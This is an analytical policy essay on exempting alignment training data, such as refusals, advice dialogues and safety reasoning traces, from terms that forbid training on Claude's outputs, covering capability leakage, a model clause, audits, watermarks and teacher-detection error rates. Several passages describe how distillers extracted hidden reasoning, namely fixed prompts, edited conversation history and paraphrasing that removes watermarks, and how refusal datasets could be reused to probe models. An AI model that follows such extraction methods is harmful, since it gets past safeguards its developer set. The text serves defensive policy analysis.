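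Sequoia Capital, whose start-ups would like to distil American models, considers distillation more important. It argues that a strong teacher model shortens the expensive last stage of turning a good base model into one near the frontier. But it too says that distillation explains only part of the Chinese lead in open models, and also credits the developers' researchers, computing power and pretrained models.

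In an April memo, the White House said that distilled models only appear to match the originals, and only on selected tests. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. If a distilled model outperforms the original at something, copying can't fully explain its ability.

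These estimates now need revising, because the totals that Anthropic published in September were about twelve times the February ones. DeepSeek's total alone was about eighty times as large, which would be hard for Lambert to dismiss as scratching the surface. He and Epoch's Jean-Stanislas Denain were still discussing that month whether distillation explains the gap between American and Chinese models (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, but that could be the result of good copying or good research.

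The most useful point in this dispute for an exemption is about giving a model a start before reinforcement learning. A developer with strong reinforcement learning but no good traces could gain a lot from a small, well-chosen set, as s1 suggests. Safety reasoning traces might serve that purpose. Refusals and stories would be much less effective, because they don't show a model working through a hard problem.

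A rival can also start from open-weight models. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* notes that the best of these are now strong enough that rivals don't need Claude's or GPT's outputs. By Epoch AI's measure, they have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. Capability leakage from Claude's safety data therefore matters only to the extent that a rival can learn something from it that it couldn't learn from DeepSeek's models. A large gap between the two as teacher models increases both this risk and the safety benefit of an exemption.

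### Harmful requests in refusal data

Refusal datasets pose a separate risk because they include the request that prompted each refusal. *STAR-1* began with about 530,000 harmful requests, including duplicates, on subjects from fraud to self-harm. Someone could discard the refusals and use the requests to probe other models for weaknesses or to train a model to comply with them.

Publishing most requests adds little danger, because asking how to do something dangerous doesn't reveal how to do it, and Wang and colleagues took their requests from datasets other researchers had already gathered. The output-use restriction also does little to reduce this danger. Requests written by people aren't model outputs, so a lab may publish them even if Anthropic's terms restrict the use of the refusals.

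The more detail safety data contains, the more dangerous knowledge it can pass along. A request that describes a half-finished plan may contain real technical knowledge. A refusal can reveal useful information by explaining too precisely why a step is dangerous. A reasoning trace is worse, since the model may work through the subject before it decides to decline. Preference data can be the worst if the rejected answer in a pair is a full and competent reply to the harmful request. A company that releases such data could remove the rejected answers, rewrite specific requests in vaguer terms and leave out the most dangerous subjects. The data would lose some training value, but a chatbot for a pharmacy or a bank rarely needs thousands of examples about weapons.

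### Which data leaks most

The table ranks the six main kinds of alignment training data by how much capability they probably pass on, from least to most. The ranking is a judgement, because no experiment has compared all six with the same teacher and student.

| Data | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal demonstrations without reasoning | Answers alone made three ordinary chat models safer | They teach little else, because they are short and solve no problem |
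| Value-teaching documents and stories | Small models became somewhat worse at coding and tool use after training on Claude's stories and advice, once the researchers had subtracted Claude's general style | The unsubtracted text may pass on some writing skill |
| Advice dialogues | The same experiment, which mixed the two | They add facts and skill at conversation |
| Preference data | A broad preference dataset raised Olmo 3's general capabilities | Safety labels alone would do less, and full answers more |
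| Safety reasoning traces | Reasoning fell by 1.1 points in students that already knew the teacher's style; 1,000 traces on mathematics and science nearly doubled another student's AIME score | A student new to the teacher would gain some general reasoning skill |
| Agent transcripts | No direct test of safety transcripts | They teach competent tool use along with caution, and developers accused of distillation wanted this skill badly |

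Preference data is the hardest to place in the table because its position depends on who wrote the answers. Labels for answers the student model wrote would belong near the top, next to plain refusals, but data in which Claude wrote both answers belongs lower, since a developer can ignore the labels and train on the better answers directly. The placement of advice dialogues on technical subjects also depends on what Claude wrote. A conversation about whether to report a colleague's faulty code passes on little capability unless Claude also fixes the code.

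## Can an exemption be defined and enforced?

An exemption that lets developers train on Claude's advice but not on its code needs a rule for a dialogue that contains both. The rule could depend on the data's content, the customer's purpose, or the data's effect on a model trained on it.

### Three ways to draw the line

A content rule lists the kinds of text that customers may train on. A reviewer can check compliance by reading the file, with a model's help if the file is long. Customers could still cheat with some effort. For example, a customer could ask Claude for a dialogue in which a student wonders whether to tell her professor that his algebra proof is wrong, and the assistant supplies a correct one. The dialogue would be about honesty, but it would also teach some algebra. A customer could also submit 20,000 refusals for inspection and withhold two million programming answers.

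A purpose rule depends on what the customer is trying to do. The company can read an application, look up the applicant's publications and watch the account's traffic, but traffic is a poor guide to purpose. Anthropic looks for heavy volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and content that would be valuable for training a model. An honest safety project's traffic looks much the same on a smaller scale, because a group that wants 20,000 refusals will probably send one template 20,000 times with a different harmful request each time. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, similarly warns that legislation against distillation could inadvertently criminalise standard academic benchmarking.

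Under an effect rule, the customer trains a small student model on the data and tests its mathematics and programming before and after. The data qualifies if the scores hardly rise. This measures capability leakage directly, but the result depends on the student. A customer who expects to fail can pick a student that already reasons well and has little left to learn, or split a large dataset into ten parts that each pass. Honest customers must still pay for the data before they know whether they may use it.

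A sensible exemption would define what customers may train on by the content of the data, and would test the effects of training on it to catch what reviewers miss. The customer's purpose should matter least, because training on a correct proof teaches a model algebra whatever the customer intended.

### A model clause

The author wrote the clause below as an illustration, using Anthropic as the example. No company has adopted it, and it does not address whether a court would enforce it.

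> 1. The customer may use outputs to train any model, including one that competes with Anthropic, if the outputs are alignment data from a registered project.
> 2. Alignment data means text that mainly (a) declines a request for help with violence, crime, self-harm, deception or the invasion of someone's privacy, or (b) explains or portrays honest, careful or considerate conduct, including in advice to a person.
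> 3. It also includes helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble those in 2(a), up to one for each refusal, and scores or labels used to judge texts of these kinds.
> 4. It excludes step-by-step working, wherever it appears; working code and tool commands; solutions to problems in mathematics, science or engineering; and text that teaches a model to hide or distort facts about governments, politicians or public events.
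> 5. Anyone who receives the data may use it on the same terms.
> 6. Anthropic will not block requests or close accounts for work that this clause permits.

**Advice dialogues** mostly pass. The conversation about the father's changed will is advice about considerate conduct, and a sentence on who can witness a will doesn't change that. The dialogue about a colleague's faulty code fails only if Claude also fixes the code. The word "mainly" will cause arguments. For example, two reviewers might classify an answer differently when someone tells the Tamil pharmacy app that she has taken a double dose, because she needs facts about the medicine as well as tact.

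**Refusal demonstrations** pass too, but the harmless requests that go with them need care. When OpenAI left such requests out of its training, the model became noticeably less helpful, so an exemption for refusals alone would tend to produce worse chatbots. But the answers to harmless requests are ordinary help, and a customer could easily hide examples that teach useful skills among them. The limit of one harmless request per refusal would allow the safety set made with DeepSeek-R1, which had up to 915 harmless requests for 1,000 harmful ones. An answer about how to kill a frozen program would still fail if it included the command.

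**Safety reasoning traces** don't qualify for the exemption. This is a loss, because reasoning models in the DeepSeek-R1 study became much less safe when the team left out the traces. Developers would have to get traces from an open-weight model or negotiate a licence with Anthropic. The definition of a trace also has to be broad, because distillers have learned to extract reasoning as ordinary text. Anthropic reported in September that Alibaba added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its working between text tags before answering. DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step, according to Anthropic. The clause does allow an assistant to tell a user why it won't falsify performance figures, since that explains its conduct. A two-page answer that weighs five options and checks each one would be borderline.

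**Agent transcripts with code** fail because they contain commands. A group could instead have Claude retell the full-disk episode as a story, which would pass. But a model that has to work on a real server would probably learn less from the story than from the transcript.

In the first of two cases from DeepSeek's February campaign, **Claude graded answers** against rubrics for use in reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic. Under the clause, the grades qualify only if the answers are refusals, advice or another permitted kind, even though DeepSeek could call the grades a kind of preference data. Without that condition, a customer could send Claude pairs of mathematical proofs and ask which is more honest. A proof that claims more than it shows is less honest, so the labels would favour correct proofs.

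Grades can pass on capability even when the student model never sees the grader's writing. In *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), small Llama and Qwen models wrote their own answers and learned only from another model's scores. Their results on code and mathematics tests rose by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Anthropic hasn't published DeepSeek's rubrics, so some of the requests may have been about safety, but the campaign's other targets make it unlikely that most were.

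Rewritten replies to politically sensitive questions are the hardest case. In a training example made from DeepSeek's "censorship-safe" rewrites, someone might ask about a dissident and the assistant would politely change the subject. This could look just like a refusal demonstration. DeepSeek's developers could sincerely say that the data teaches a model to avoid requests their government considers harmful, so a clause that exempted all data for "avoiding harmful requests" would cover it.

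The model clause keeps such data out by listing the harms and by excluding text that teaches a model to hide political facts. This requires Anthropic or a reviewer to judge political text. A bank's chatbot that declines to say which party to vote for should pass, because it withholds only an opinion. If it also refuses to explain what each party proposes for mortgages, it might fail, even though the bank only wants to stay out of trouble.

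### From registration to audit

Checking would mostly burden honest groups, because nobody running thousands of false accounts will register. The table gives the author's rough estimates for a university group that wants 20,000 refusals and 3 million tokens of advice dialogues.

| Step | What the group does | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Describes the data and the model it will train | Half a day |
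| Verification | Shows identification and gets a university official to sign | Half a day of work and a wait of two to six weeks |
| Volume limit | Counts tokens and applies again if it needs more | Nothing for most projects |
| Deposit | Removes personal details, documents the dataset and uploads it | Two days |
| Test on a small model | Fine-tunes the model several times and scores it | About $100 in computing and a week of a student's time |
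| Audit | Produces records and answers questions | Five days, if auditors choose the project |

The total is about eight working days before any audit. A group that could get a corpus nearly as good from a DeepSeek model would probably do that instead, so heavy checks could make the exemption useless to the people it was meant for.

**Registration** should require only notice. If it required Anthropic's approval, the exemption would amount to permission on request. Anthropic could have ten working days to object, and would have to give a reason based on the clause. To protect start-ups' plans, an outside body could keep the register and tell Anthropic only the account and the kind of data to expect. Anthropic could then set its filters to let those requests through.

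**Verification** matters because impostors pose as the people an exemption should help. In February Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations. A university email address is therefore weak evidence. So is a paid account, since distillers also use stolen credit cards and API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. Anthropic already makes the users of some suspicious accounts verify their identity, and bans the accounts of those who don't. For an exemption, a signature from the university's contracts office would be better, because the company can phone the office to confirm it.

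**A volume limit** has to apply per institution, not per account. Anthropic says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. If each account could take 10 million tokens, that network could take 200 billion. The limit also has to allow for discarded drafts. Anthropic's six steps for advice dialogues produce two versions of the user's message and two of the answer, so roughly half of what Claude writes never reaches the final dataset. A limit of 10 million tokens would still leave some room for a 3-million-token corpus. A volume limit can't replace the ban on reasoning traces, because even a thousand good traces can be valuable.

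**The deposit** lets the outside body check whether the group followed the content rule. The group gives the body a complete copy of its dataset, which the body can keep confidential until the group publishes its paper. The body can then compare the dataset with Anthropic's records of what the account received. If the group collected 40 million tokens and deposited 3 million, it would have to explain the difference. A group could escape this check by collecting programming answers through another account.

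Before anyone releases the data, the group should test it on a small model that hasn't already trained on a frontier model's reasoning. It should train one copy of that model on Claude's text and another on an open-weight model's answers to the same prompts. Only the extra gain from Claude's text would count against the exemption.

Computing is cheap here. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student on s1's thousand traces took about seven chip-hours, or $21 at an assumed $3 an hour, so $100 would cover nearly five such runs. Measuring a small gain is harder. Suppose the limit is a rise of 2 percentage points, and each model answers about half of n questions correctly. If the two scores vary independently, the standard error of their difference is

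√(0.5/n).

A test needs 5,000 questions for a 2-point difference between two models to equal two standard errors, but the AIME contest has 30. Giving both models the same questions reduces the number needed, but a group still couldn't rely on one small test.

An audit checks that the group trained on what it deposited. The auditor should be independent, because Anthropic shouldn't get to inspect a rival's unreleased model. If each audit took up a working week of a group's time and auditors chose one project in ten at random, groups would lose an average of half a day per project. A small group might still not want to risk losing a whole week just before a conference deadline.

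### The October defences

Technical barriers affect honest and dishonest customers alike. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. The figure is mainly about reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected technique would make the reduction look larger than it is.

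The company has good reason to concentrate on protecting reasoning. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site. An exemption for refusals and advice would leave this protection in place, since the model clause excludes reasoning.

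Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page, explains one of the barriers. Developers who connect their own software to Claude receive its reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic's service now returns an error if the earlier messages, instructions or tools have changed. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but only accounts opened since 31 August on several other models.

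This breaks some ordinary software, such as programs that shorten a long conversation by summarising earlier turns or change an agent's tools halfway through a task. Developers can have the service drop the affected reasoning and continue, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase output tokens, which customers pay for. Anthropic also offers new tools for making the same changes safely. The rule would barely affect a group that generates each advice dialogue in a fresh conversation.

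The filter for attempts to extract reasoning is more likely to affect such a group. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to 许. At 0.1%, a group that sent 20,000 innocent requests would have about 20 blocked. The rate could be higher for safety projects, because thousands of similar requests for carefully explained answers look more like distillation than most customers' work. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, and it sets tighter limits on accounts that keep sending them. These measures make sense against distillers, but they would penalise a registered group for the filter's mistakes unless Anthropic exempted its account.

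The defences also cost Anthropic money. 许 reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. A company willing to lose that revenue could presumably afford to review a few hundred registered projects.

### Tracing a model to its teacher

If a developer ignores the clause, Anthropic might still find evidence in the finished model, such as a watermark. When Claude could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a secret key and the preceding words determine which word it uses. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can check whether a long text follows it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would mark their text this way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and that older models would later do the same.

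A student trained on watermarked text can pick up the teacher's slight preferences, an effect researchers call radioactivity. *TextSeal* (2026) found that all three watermarks it tested passed reliably to a student. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰ from earlier work. A p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least this strong if the student had never trained on watermarked text, so these results look conclusive.

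Real error rates can be higher than the calculated ones. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) trained a Llama model on 40,000 watermarked passages, about 20 million tokens, and found the watermark in that model's own writing. But its test flagged writing by models trained on unwatermarked text from a teacher model slightly more often than the intended 1%. The paper recommends including such models for comparison in any test of this kind.

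Watermarked text also has to make up enough of the training data to be detected. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that detection worked without access to a student model's parameters when at least 10% of its fine-tuning data carried the mark. Three million tokens of Claude's advice would be 0.015% of a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's, which has 20 billion tokens. A watermark test could easily miss a dataset that small, though it might catch bulk copying, which matters more.

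Anthropic says its watermark is weaker in short texts, factual passages and code, and that a complete rewrite removes it. Distillers mostly want code and reasoning, and they can have another model paraphrase Claude's answers before training on them. A watermark also doesn't help with text collected before it existed, a limitation that *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out for such protections in general.

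An exemption would also make watermarks harder to interpret. At present, Claude's watermark in a rival chatbot suggests that somebody broke the terms. Under an exemption, it might only show that the rival had trained on permitted refusals. Anthropic could give registered projects a second watermark key, so that permitted text carried a different pattern. The ordinary pattern would then be stronger evidence of a violation, though the rival might have picked it up from web pages that Claude wrote for other people.

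Grades contain no text to watermark, but Li and colleagues found a way to mark them. Their grader adds 5% of the scale to the score of any reasonably good answer that has a secretly chosen feature, such as a certain style of quotation marks, and subtracts 5% for the opposite feature. Student models trained on these scores gradually adopt the preferred features. The test flagged all eight marked models and none of 40 unmarked ones, but 40 models are too few to establish a very low error rate. If the true false-positive rate were 7%, the test would still clear all 40 about one time in twenty.

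### Identifying a teacher without a watermark

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, looked for a teacher's influence in text that carries no mark. They take answers from several possible teachers and ask how probable the student finds them, compared with an earlier version of the same student. For an answer y, the score is

ℓ_R(y) − ℓ_S(y),

where ℓ is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, S is the student and R is the earlier version. A high score means that training made the student more inclined to write as that teacher does. The teacher with the highest score is the likeliest source.

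The method identified the real teacher for all 19 students the team had trained, provided that teacher was among the candidates. In one test, 32 training examples were enough. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it, but for none of them when the team scored only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. Because Claude's reasoning is hidden, outsiders would struggle to trace a student to it, although Anthropic could use its own copies.

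Identifying the most likely teacher among several candidates is much easier than deciding whether the student learned from any of them. To decide this, Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the runner-up. A threshold that was 85.5% accurate on their own students was only 53.6% accurate on the public models, little better than chance. Refitting the threshold on the public models raised accuracy to 92.9%.

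False accusations depended on whether the team had calibrated the test on students of the same teacher. If it had, there were no false detections in 19 trials with the real teacher removed from the list. If it hadn't, there were five. The method also missed six of the seven students trained by a Llama model that doesn't write reasoning traces, which suggests that it might often miss students trained on plain refusals. (An older method that *Retrospective Distillation Attribution* describes has no built-in way to answer "none of these", so it would accuse somebody every time.)

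Even a much better test would accuse many innocent developers if violators are rare. Suppose 1,000 developers release chatbots and ten of them trained on Claude's outputs in breach of the clause. A test catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9 violators and about 10 of the 990 innocent developers, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong. In general, the chance that a flagged developer is guilty is

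πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of violators, s is the share of them that the test catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0099), or about 48%.

| False-positive rate | Violators flagged | Innocent developers flagged | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
| 5% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| 26%, as in 5 of 19 trials | 9 | About 260 | 3% |

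Requiring two tests to agree would help if their mistakes were unrelated. In that case, two tests that each had a 1% false-positive rate would both flag about 0.1 of the 990 innocent developers and about 8 of the 10 violators. But if a start-up had innocently downloaded a file of Claude's answers, a watermark test and a teacher-identification test might both flag the start-up for that same reason.

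Anthropic should therefore use such tests to decide whom to question, and look for other evidence before it closes an account. The deposit would help a start-up that had trained on a university's registered refusals. The start-up could point to the sealed copy, and an auditor could check whether training a similar model on those refusals alone produces the same test result.
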